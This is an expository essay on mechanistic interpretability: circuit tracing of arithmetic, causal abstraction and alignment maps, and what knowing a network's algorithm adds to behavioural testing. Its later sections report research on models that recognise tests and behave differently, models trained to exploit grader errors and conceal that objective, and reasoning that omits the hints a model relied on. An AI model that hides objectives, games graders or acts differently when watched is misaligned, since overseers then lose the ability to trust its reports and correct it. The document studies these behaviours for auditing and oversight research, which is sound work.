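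The last step of the method matters because the replacement may compute the same output in a different way from the original model. Without the error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model matched that model's next token on only 50% of a set of moderately difficult prompts. The method also holds attention fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

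### Adding 36 and 59

In one of these cases, the sum 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two main paths running in parallel. One used the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1, but the graph did not show this method. The model probably learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, and learned to do sums separately, by being trained to produce the right token. Its explanation is another output that researchers need to explain, and is only weak evidence of how it got 95.

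Feucht's group found a similar mismatch between a representation and the algorithm. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as points on a circle, but to find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later turns 14 into February. Nanda's network would go round the circle instead. In Llama, the circle of months is absent at the point where the model combines the inputs. When the researchers patched the result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually output 14 or, unexpectedly, 114.

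The circles it does use at that point have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. For the number 14, the circle with period 2 encodes that it is even, and the one with period 5 encodes that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, which together determine the last digit. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. The model also uses these neurons for weekdays, hours and plain sums. Setting them to zero made the model less accurate, but it could still do the addition. To change the answer by adjusting the circles, the researchers had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, so other parts of the model probably contribute as well.

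### Trying the tools on known machines

Researchers can check such methods on systems whose workings they already know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard techniques from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They knew every transistor and connection in the chip. They had it run three video games, including Donkey Kong, and treated these as its behaviour.

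Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the games. A neuroscientist who interpreted this like a result from a brain might conclude that one of these transistors was specific to Donkey Kong, but it does something more basic that the game needs, such as part of an addition. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the screen, though they had no direct role in controlling it. Statistical analysis identified a few real features, such as the chip's clock signal. None of the techniques produced an engineer's description of the chip, in which logic gates form adders and registers.

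Jonas and Kording agree that a chip is very different from a brain, but they argue that if a method fails on a simple, fully observed system, we need some other reason to trust it on a complicated one. Another objection is that the experiments were too limited. Three games are a poor set of inputs, and someone who could feed the chip chosen pairs of numbers would find the adder much sooner.

The second reply is more encouraging for work on neural networks, because researchers can choose any input and test a proposed algorithm by swapping activations. The warning about ablation still applies. Someone who studied only questions about months might conclude that the 28 neurons in Llama handle only months, when they add numbers of all kinds.

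Researchers also build networks to contain a known algorithm. *Tracr* (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) translates short programs directly into the weights of a transformer. One network built this way calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a tool that removes connections one at a time and keeps those that affect the output. With suitable settings, it recovered the circuits of two Tracr networks.

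Translated networks are much tidier than trained ones, so this is an easy test. *InterpBench* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains networks so that a chosen circuit performs the task while the weights look more like those of an ordinary network. Even when a tool finds all the right connections, a researcher still has to work out the procedure from them. In 2024, He and colleagues thought that much interpretability research was still at the implementation level.

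### The cost of finding a circuit

Finding a network's circuits exactly may be too hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) study problems such as deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most *k* units that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. This problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and it is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every input. Most of the problems remain intractable even when particular features of the network or circuit are small, and accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help.

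One weaker goal, finding a working circuit with at least one unit it can't do without, is easy to reach. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and a researcher removes them in a fixed order. The output is right with none removed and wrong with all removed, so at some point removing one more unit must make it wrong. The researcher can find such a point in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range. The circuit left just before that point works, but it may also contain hundreds of units it doesn't need.

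These results cover the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. Practical tools do find small circuits. But under standard assumptions, no fast method can always find the smallest one, so a researcher who reports a circuit usually can't show that no simpler one exists.

### What researchers have recovered by 2026

Lindsey's group also looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the next line, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. The model seems to have picked the rhyme first and written towards it. Together with the arithmetic, this gives a fair picture of how complete the successes are:

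| Task | Network | How much of the algorithm researchers have recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | One-layer transformer | Nearly all: a formula explains 95% of the variation in output scores |
| Adding months and hours | Llama-3.1-8B | The main steps and 28 neurons, with other contributions unexplained |
| Adding two small numbers | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two main paths |
| Capital of a city's state | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The intermediate step, plus a shortcut |
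| Planning a rhyme | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Planned words, in about half of the poems |

Both language models date from 2024. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Keller and Eisenmann, writing in July 2026, think the field is still far from explaining everything language models do.

Even with more work, researchers using the same tools might not find a single algorithm for each task. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models typically run several mechanisms of uneven quality at once, and that different combinations can be enough for the same task. The shortcut to Austin and the arithmetic the model can still do without the 28 neurons both fit this account. If Queloz and Beckmann are right, a researcher may disable a mechanism the model uses and see no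 change in the answer, because another mechanism compensates.

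## When does a network count as implementing an algorithm?

To report that a network adds on a circle, a researcher has to match the steps of a procedure to patterns of activation. Long before anyone traced a circuit in a language model, philosophers argued about how much freedom this kind of matching should be allowed, and some concluded that with enough freedom, almost any object implements any computation.

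### The computing rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam based his argument on finite-state automata, which are machines with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Suppose one such machine alternates between "on" and "off". Over four minutes, a rock warms up, loses a few atoms and moves slightly under the moon's pull, so its exact physical state never repeats. Call its states in those four minutes r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If "on" means r₁ or r₃ and "off" means r₂ or r₄, the rock goes through on, off, on, off, as the machine does. The same method works for other machines and objects. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reports that Putnam took this as a reason not to base the study of the mind on computation.

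John Searle similarly claimed that his wall must contain some pattern of moving molecules with the same structure as the word processor WordStar. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", meaning that the physical facts alone do not determine which symbols an object is processing.

Chalmers replied that the rock matches only the one run that happened. Suppose the machine also has a reset button that sends it to a third state. Nobody pressed the button during the four minutes, so the translation does not specify what the rock would have done if someone had. An object that implements the machine must also behave correctly in cases that did not occur. Chalmers added that when a computation's state has several parts, each must correspond to a separate part of the object, with matching causal links between them.

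Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with the weaker claim that every open system, over a limited time, implements the record of one program running on one input. That may matter for theories of consciousness, which were Bishop's concern. But an explanation of how a network adds has to cover sums it hasn't been given yet, so Chalmers's condition seems right here.

The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* argues that the translation is at fault. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on could "implement" any program if each number stood for the corresponding step of the program. The translation would then be a list of the program's steps, and the numbers would contribute nothing.

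### Swapping a partial sum

Trained networks are well suited to Chalmers's condition, because researchers can run them again and make the other cases happen. Causal abstraction turns the condition into a test. An alignment assigns each variable of a proposed algorithm to its own part of the network, along with a rule for reading the variable's value from the activations there. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions always have matching effects:

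$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $N_i$ is the network after intervention *i*, τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention into a change to the algorithm *A*. The left side is the translated result of running the network after the intervention. The right side is the result of running *A* with the corresponding change. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show that many interpretability methods, including circuit analysis and sparse dictionaries, fit this framework.

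The usual intervention, called an interchange intervention, gives a variable the value it has on a different input. In the network this is activation patching, and making the same swap in the algorithm predicts what should happen in the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. The proposed algorithm adds *x* and *y*, then adds *z* to the result.

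1. Given 1, 2 and 3, the algorithm computes 1 + 2 = 3 and then 3 + 3 = 6.
2. Given 4, 5 and 6, its partial sum is 9. Putting this 9 into the run on 1, 2 and 3 changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Now patch the network in the same way, moving the activations that supposedly hold the partial sum from its run on 4, 5 and 6 into its run on 1, 2 and 3. If the proposal is right, the output is 12.

A single success proves little. With these numbers, a network that started by adding *x* and *z*, or *y* and *z*, would also output 12, because every digit is 3 higher in the second run. Taking the activations from a run on 4, 9 and 5 instead separates the possibilities:

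| What the swapped part holds | Output with activations from 4, 5, 6 | Output with activations from 4, 9, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 16 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 11 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

For a perfect match, the outputs must agree for every pair of inputs. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and therefore a million pairs. Researchers usually test a sample and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

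Real networks often match an algorithm only in part. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. Between layers 5 and 11, each algorithm that uses a partial sum correctly predicted the results of some swaps, and the fit changed gradually from layer to layer. The model doesn't seem to finish one addition before starting the next.

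A partial sum may also have no units of its own. Suppose *s* is the partial sum *x* + *y*, two units have activations *a*₁ = *s* + 2*z* and *a*₂ = 2*s* + *z*, and the output is a third of their total. Neither unit holds *s*, so swapping either one alone gives a wrong answer. But *s* equals (2*a*₂ − *a*₁)/3, and *z* equals (2*a*₁ − *a*₂)/3. On the input 1, 2, 3, both activations are 9, so *s* = 3 and *z* = 3. Inserting the partial sum from the input 4, 9, 5 means changing *s* to 13, keeping *z* at 3, and recomputing the activations, which become 19 and 29. The output is then 48/3 = 16, matching the prediction in the table.

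A reversible translation like this is called an alignment map. Distributed alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds the map by training. A program adjusts the map until swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. This is efficient, but it means the program is optimising the map to pass the test.

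### When the map does the computing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if alignment maps can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
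- at every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, a map can identify the inputs from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and select activations that make the rest of the network produce that output. The map does the computing, as it did in the example where the whole numbers "implemented" a program.

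Sutter and colleagues trained some of these maps, because a proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. They used linear maps, which combine activations only by weighted sums, and flexible maps, which are reversible neural networks. In their equality task, a small network is given four objects and must determine whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether these two answers are the same. The linear maps fit much worse in the third layer, as in earlier research, which would suggest that the comparisons are harder to find there. The flexible maps fit almost perfectly in every layer.

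They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then uses the order to choose a name. Flexible maps matched it even to networks that could not do the task:

| Network | Solves its task? | Accuracy on swaps with a flexible map |
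|---|---|---|
| Equality network, trained | Yes | Nearly perfect |
| Equality network, untrained | No | Over 80% |
| Pythia with 160 or 410 million weights, trained | Yes | Nearly perfect |
| Pythia with 31 or 70 million weights, trained | No | Lower than before training |
| Pythia, all four sizes, untrained | No | 100% |

The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it doesn't cover the untrained models. These models couldn't complete the sentences by themselves, and the map alone didn't change that, because without a swap it translates activations and then translates them back, leaving them unchanged. After a swap, however, the models chose exactly the names that the algorithm predicted.

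Even with the flexible maps, an algorithm for the equality task that starts by copying the first object matched the network only about half the time, though Sutter and colleagues suspect that a larger map would have succeeded.

### Several explanations that all pass

A second problem remains even without learned maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logic gates such as exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR, including "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". These algorithms have different intermediate values. When both inputs are 1, both parts of the first formula, "*a* or *b*" and "both", are true, while both parts of the second are false.

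One network in the study had two hidden layers of three units, small enough to search exhaustively. The search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the units of each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, giving 45,543 explanations. A search in the other direction started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network where swaps had the predicted effects. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 successful alignments in total.

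As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These networks are far simpler than language models, and perhaps larger systems with harder tasks leave less room for alternatives. The evidence so far suggests that some of the problem remains. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave language models of up to 1.7 billion weights questions that take two steps. One question, whose answer is Scar, requires first identifying the main character of *The Lion King* as Simba. When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons into this run from a run that asked only for the main character, the models usually answered Simba instead of Scar.

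Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Of the questions where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz based this result on the scores the models gave to the two answers and did not check what the models would write for these separate subsets.

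Finding several circuits for a behaviour is a smaller problem than finding several algorithms, because the circuits may all carry out the same procedure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and interprets them this way. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, because many combinations of connections in a large network have nearly the same effect on the output.

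*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of how better tests can help. Units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A, a circuit with only B, and a circuit with both all reproduce this behaviour. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. But if the input is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1, the output becomes 1, while the circuit with only A predicts no change. Only the circuit with both units predicts the effect of every such intervention.

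Researchers can also settle narrower questions than "what is the algorithm?". He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, calculate how many interventions it takes to establish a claim such as "three attention heads are enough to carry the answer". (Each layer of a transformer divides its attention among several heads.) If α is the accepted risk of wrongly asserting the claim, the average number of trials is at least

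$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

where *D*\* measures how much evidence each trial gives against the most similar network for which the claim is false. With a 5% risk and a *D*\* of 0.01, the minimum is about 300 trials. If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials is enough. The researchers certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. However, several sets of three heads may be enough in the same model, so certifying the claim doesn't single out one explanation.

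### Which maps to allow

The most common reply to Sutter's theorem is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that a network stores each variable along particular directions in the space of its activations, as in the example with *a*₁ and *a*₂. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites considerable support for the assumption. In a network trained on the equality task, for instance, researchers could not match the two comparisons to sets of units, but found them after rotating the space of activations. In the largest Pythia model Sutter tested, the fit with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the fit with the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start.

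Some networks store variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of an activation pattern identifies the symbol and its size identifies the symbol's position. No linear map can separate the positions, because a symbol lies on the same line at every position. In 2025 they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model, though this may partly be because researchers have mostly searched with linear maps. Linear maps aren't a complete safeguard either, since in Sutter's experiments swaps made with them sometimes gave the right output more often than the network did on its own.

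Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study a different restriction. They group activations into blocks, one for each concept, and allow any reversible change within a block but no mixing between blocks. Mixing can complicate interventions. Suppose two variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, are each 0 or 1, and we replace them with *Y*₁, which is 1 when *X*₁ and *X*₂ differ, and *Y*₂, which equals *X*₂. Setting *X*₁ to 0 now means copying *Y*₂ into *Y*₁, so the change to one variable depends on the value of the other. Zaghw et al. prove that changes within blocks, together with reordering, are the largest class of changes guaranteed to preserve every abstraction built on those blocks. The restriction permits non-linear maps and excludes some linear ones, but it assumes that the researcher already knows which activations belong together.

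Another option is to prefer simple maps and simple algorithms, which would rule out a translation that is just a list of steps. But it is hard to decide how much weight to give simplicity. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. Méloux's group asks whether one extra unit is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation. Preferring simplicity also assumes that the network's own procedure is simple, which would be false of a network that runs several uneven mechanisms at once.

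Testing on new inputs is more informative. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the match largely disappeared, apparently because the map had learned how to handle particular names. But this test assumes that the network treats new inputs as it treats old ones. If the test fails, the map may be at fault, or the network may use the algorithm for familiar names and something else for unfamiliar ones.

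### Implementing and explaining

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some map from a permitted class. They are inclined to allow every reversible map, because even a strange one gives control over the network, at least in principle. But an algorithm that a network implements in this weak sense need not explain the network's behaviour.

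A circuit for the equality task illustrates the difference. One part compares the first pair of objects, and a separate part works out the final answer from all four. No part compares the second pair, but one can calculate the result of that comparison from the other two values. For example, if the first pair match and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match too. Under a map that does this calculation, the circuit implements the algorithm with two comparisons. However, to set the first comparison to "same", one has to fix one value and also rewire the part that gives the answer so that it considers only the second pair.

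According to Geiger and colleagues, people expect an explanation to predict new cases, so they hesitate to say that this circuit uses two comparisons. Suppose a child can do the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child does the task by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to do it with arrows too. We have no reason to expect the same of the strange circuit. They also report that in language models, variables that researchers had located with linear maps helped predict where a model would succeed on altered tasks, such as judging whether a price lies in a given range when the currency changes.

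This division seems right, but it makes "implements" much weaker than most readers would assume. Saying that a network implements an algorithm is informative only if the researchers also state which class of maps they allowed and on which inputs they tested the match.

### Reading a network as a logic

Logicians had been matching networks to formal systems since 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts studied idealised neurons that either fire or don't. A neuron with two inputs of strength 1 computes "and" if it fires when the total reaches 2, and "or" if it fires when the total reaches 1. According to Isaac and colleagues, McCulloch and Pitts proved that logical formulas with times attached can describe any network of this kind, so that which neurons fire at one moment follows logically from which fired the moment before. They also proved the reverse, that a network exists for any such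 set of formulas. Such results are called representation theorems.

Later theorems use non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, we can normally conclude that a bird flies, but not after learning that it is a penguin. A network with three units can represent this. The "bird" unit sends a signal of 1 to the "flies" unit, the "penguin" unit sends −1, and "flies" turns on if the total is above zero.

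| "Bird" | "Penguin" | Total signal | "Flies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 1 | On |
| On | On | 1 − 1 = 0 | Off |
| Off | Off | 0 | Off |

Christian Balkenius and Peter Gärdenfors generalised the idea to networks that settle into a stable state on a fixed input. They showed that the relation between input and stable state satisfies the axioms of a non-monotonic logic. In Hannes Leitgeb's version, "φ normally implies ψ" is true of a network if the state it reaches on input φ contains the information ψ. Leitgeb proved that the statements true of a network always satisfy a system of rules called C, and that any consistent set of statements closed under those rules is exactly the set true of some network. One rule of C is that if birds normally fly and normally have feathers, then birds with feathers normally fly. A statement can correspond to a pattern spread over many units, so the theorem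 also covers networks without a "bird" unit.

These results bear on an old dispute, in which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought has a structure that neural networks lack unless they merely implement a system of symbols. For example, someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Leitgeb's theorems suggest that networks and symbolic systems can represent the same things. But Isaac and colleagues caution that the theorems assume a particular ordering of a network's states by how much information they contain, and nobody has established that the networks in the dispute have such an ordering.

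Even if they do, being interpretable as a logic is much weaker than carrying out a given piece of reasoning. Leitgeb's statements connect an input with the network's final state and leave out the steps in between. Suppose a network has units for "sparrow", "penguin", "bird" and "flies". The "sparrow" and "penguin" units both turn on "bird", "bird" turns on "flies", and "penguin" suppresses "flies". A second network has no "bird" unit and simply connects "sparrow" to "flies". Both networks give the same answers about sparrows and penguins, so the same logical statements about these two species are true of both. But the first applies a general rule with an exception, while the second has a list of species that fly. An intervention can distinguish them, because cutting the suppressing connection in the first network changes its answer for penguins to "flies", and the second network has no such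 connection to cut.

The theorem is also too general to reveal much about any one network. If every network with the required ordering obeys the rules of C, we learn nothing new about a particular one by finding that it obeys them. McCulloch and Pitts's formulas describe a network's activity step by step, but they restate its wiring in another notation, much as the forward pass restates a trained network's weights.

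## What does knowledge of the algorithm add to tests of behaviour?

Suppose two programs decide whether a year is a leap year. One checks only whether the year is divisible by four. The other applies the full rule, under which a century year such as 1900 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The programs give the same answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a tester could try all 199 of them and find no difference. Anyone who reads the programs can see that they will give different answers for 2100.

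The case for studying algorithms as well as behaviour rests on this point. Like training, tests cover only finitely many inputs, and two algorithms that agree on those can differ elsewhere. Tests do support a statistical conclusion. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* randomly chosen tests is

$$(1-p)^n$$

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 passes, one can therefore be fairly confident that the system fails on fewer than 3 inputs in 10,000. But if people use it ten million times a day, that still allows almost 3,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests and the real uses come from the same pool of inputs.

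For many purposes, broad testing is enough. A device that will stop working before 2100 doesn't need the full leap-year rule, and testers can look for inputs that cause errors instead of choosing inputs at random. Researchers work out a network's algorithm from experiments that also cover a limited set of inputs, and someone who trusts their account beyond those inputs may stop testing too soon.

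### Models that suspect a test

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. This weakens behavioural evidence, because a model may then pass any number of tests and still act differently in use.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour at all in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, which is a direction in the space of a model's activations. To get one, researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts, here differing in whether they suggest a test, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They then remove some of this difference, *v*, from the activations *h* while the model works:

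$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the change. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases. That figure isn't its rate in ordinary use, because the method suppressed the model's suspicion only partly and may have had side effects. Still, the result showed that the 0% was not reliable by itself.

Suspecting that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared tests with similar situations in real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose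 shifted them in opposite directions.

A newer model may react more strongly to being told that a task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as very tentative, in which a line was added to a task to indicate that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

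### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

To test whether access to a model's internals helps investigators, researchers can give a model a hidden objective and compare how well investigators find it with and without that access. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents about errors in the automatic graders used for reinforcement learning, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. According to the documents, one error was that graders prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The model also began to exploit errors that had appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of pleasing graders. They then trained it to conceal that objective.

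Four teams who knew nothing about the training then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse dictionaries, unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

The three winning teams had the model's weights, but they could also read the documents that had given the model its objective. A comparison of four teams therefore can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, though the result is often described as a success for interpretability. The comparison does suggest that an outside auditor who can only chat with a model is at a serious disadvantage.

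Human teams can't repeat such an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore gave the job to an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

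| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many openings of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

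The three best tools don't look inside the network. The tools that do look inside helped most on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. On those models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent was slightly less successful with these tools than with chat alone.

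Honesty steering shows how partial access can mislead. The steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but couldn't interpret it. Sparse dictionaries revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests in a model that secretly cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked the model generic questions about puzzles and coding.

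Sparse dictionaries did help the agent identify a model's bias against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with a dictionary and 1 of 16 without. But continuing raw text, with a helper model, raised this to 15 of 16.

A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Their models may also be unusually easy targets, because each had a single behaviour deliberately trained into it. Even so, the results count against assuming that examining a model's internals is always better than doing more testing.

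### Is written reasoning an account of the algorithm?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of this text is better understood as part of their algorithm than as a description of it. Suppose a model multiplies 37 by 24 by writing that 37 × 20 is 740 and 37 × 4 is 148, and then adds them to get 888. The model reads its own text as it writes, so the text serves as its memory. If someone changes the 740 to 750 and the model answers 898, it was using the written steps to compute its answer. If the model still answers 888, it may have had the answer already, in which case the written steps only describe a way of getting it.

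Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to tell the two apart by testing when an answer becomes available. They stopped the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at many points in their reasoning and predicted the final answer in three ways: by applying a probe to the activations, by prompting the model to answer at once, and by having another language model look for a conclusion in the text so far. On easy questions, which mostly tested recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text gave a conclusion. On hard science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

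The table shows how differently the probe's and the text reader's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means they rose together.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on easy questions was therefore not needed to produce the answer. Some of it may still have been a real check, as when a person who is fairly sure of an answer works through it anyway. Passages in which a model revised its reasoning appeared almost only in responses where the probe also found a large shift.

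Other studies plant a cause and see whether the text mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models with public weights 498 multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. The measure is:

$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

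The overall rate was 69.7% (7,161 of 10,276), and it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also depended heavily on the hint and the judging method. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning actually relied on the hint. The alternative method accepted certain keywords as sufficient evidence and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint said | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
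|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

An earlier experiment of the same kind, by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), found acknowledgement rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was higher, at 74.8%, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. These percentages aren't fixed properties of a model. Some answers may also have changed by chance when the prompt changed, and in those cases the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge.

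Another objection is that an incomplete account is not necessarily false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that it can mention a hint the model didn't use. Any short text omits most of what happens in a network. But the omission is what matters to someone trying to catch a model relying on a stolen answer key. Users who see only the final answer are even less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged it about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their answers.

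The text can also suggest differences in mechanism that nobody has established. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models departed from a document they were supposed to follow. Claude Sonnet usually argued first that the document was misinformation, while GPT-4o mostly discussed the document's structure and never mentioned departing from it. The paper infers that the models failed through different reasoning mechanisms. That may be right, but two models could also override a document in the same way and differ only in what they write about it. A model's description can differ from its method, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers one way and described another.

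Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, applied Marr's levels to written reasoning. They sorted 28 elements of reasoning into groups:

- Properties that valid reasoning must have, such as not contradicting itself, belong to the computational level.
- Ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or by time, and operations such as checking and backtracking belong to the algorithmic level.
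- Controls such as choosing a strategy fall between the two, where resource-rational analysis also works.

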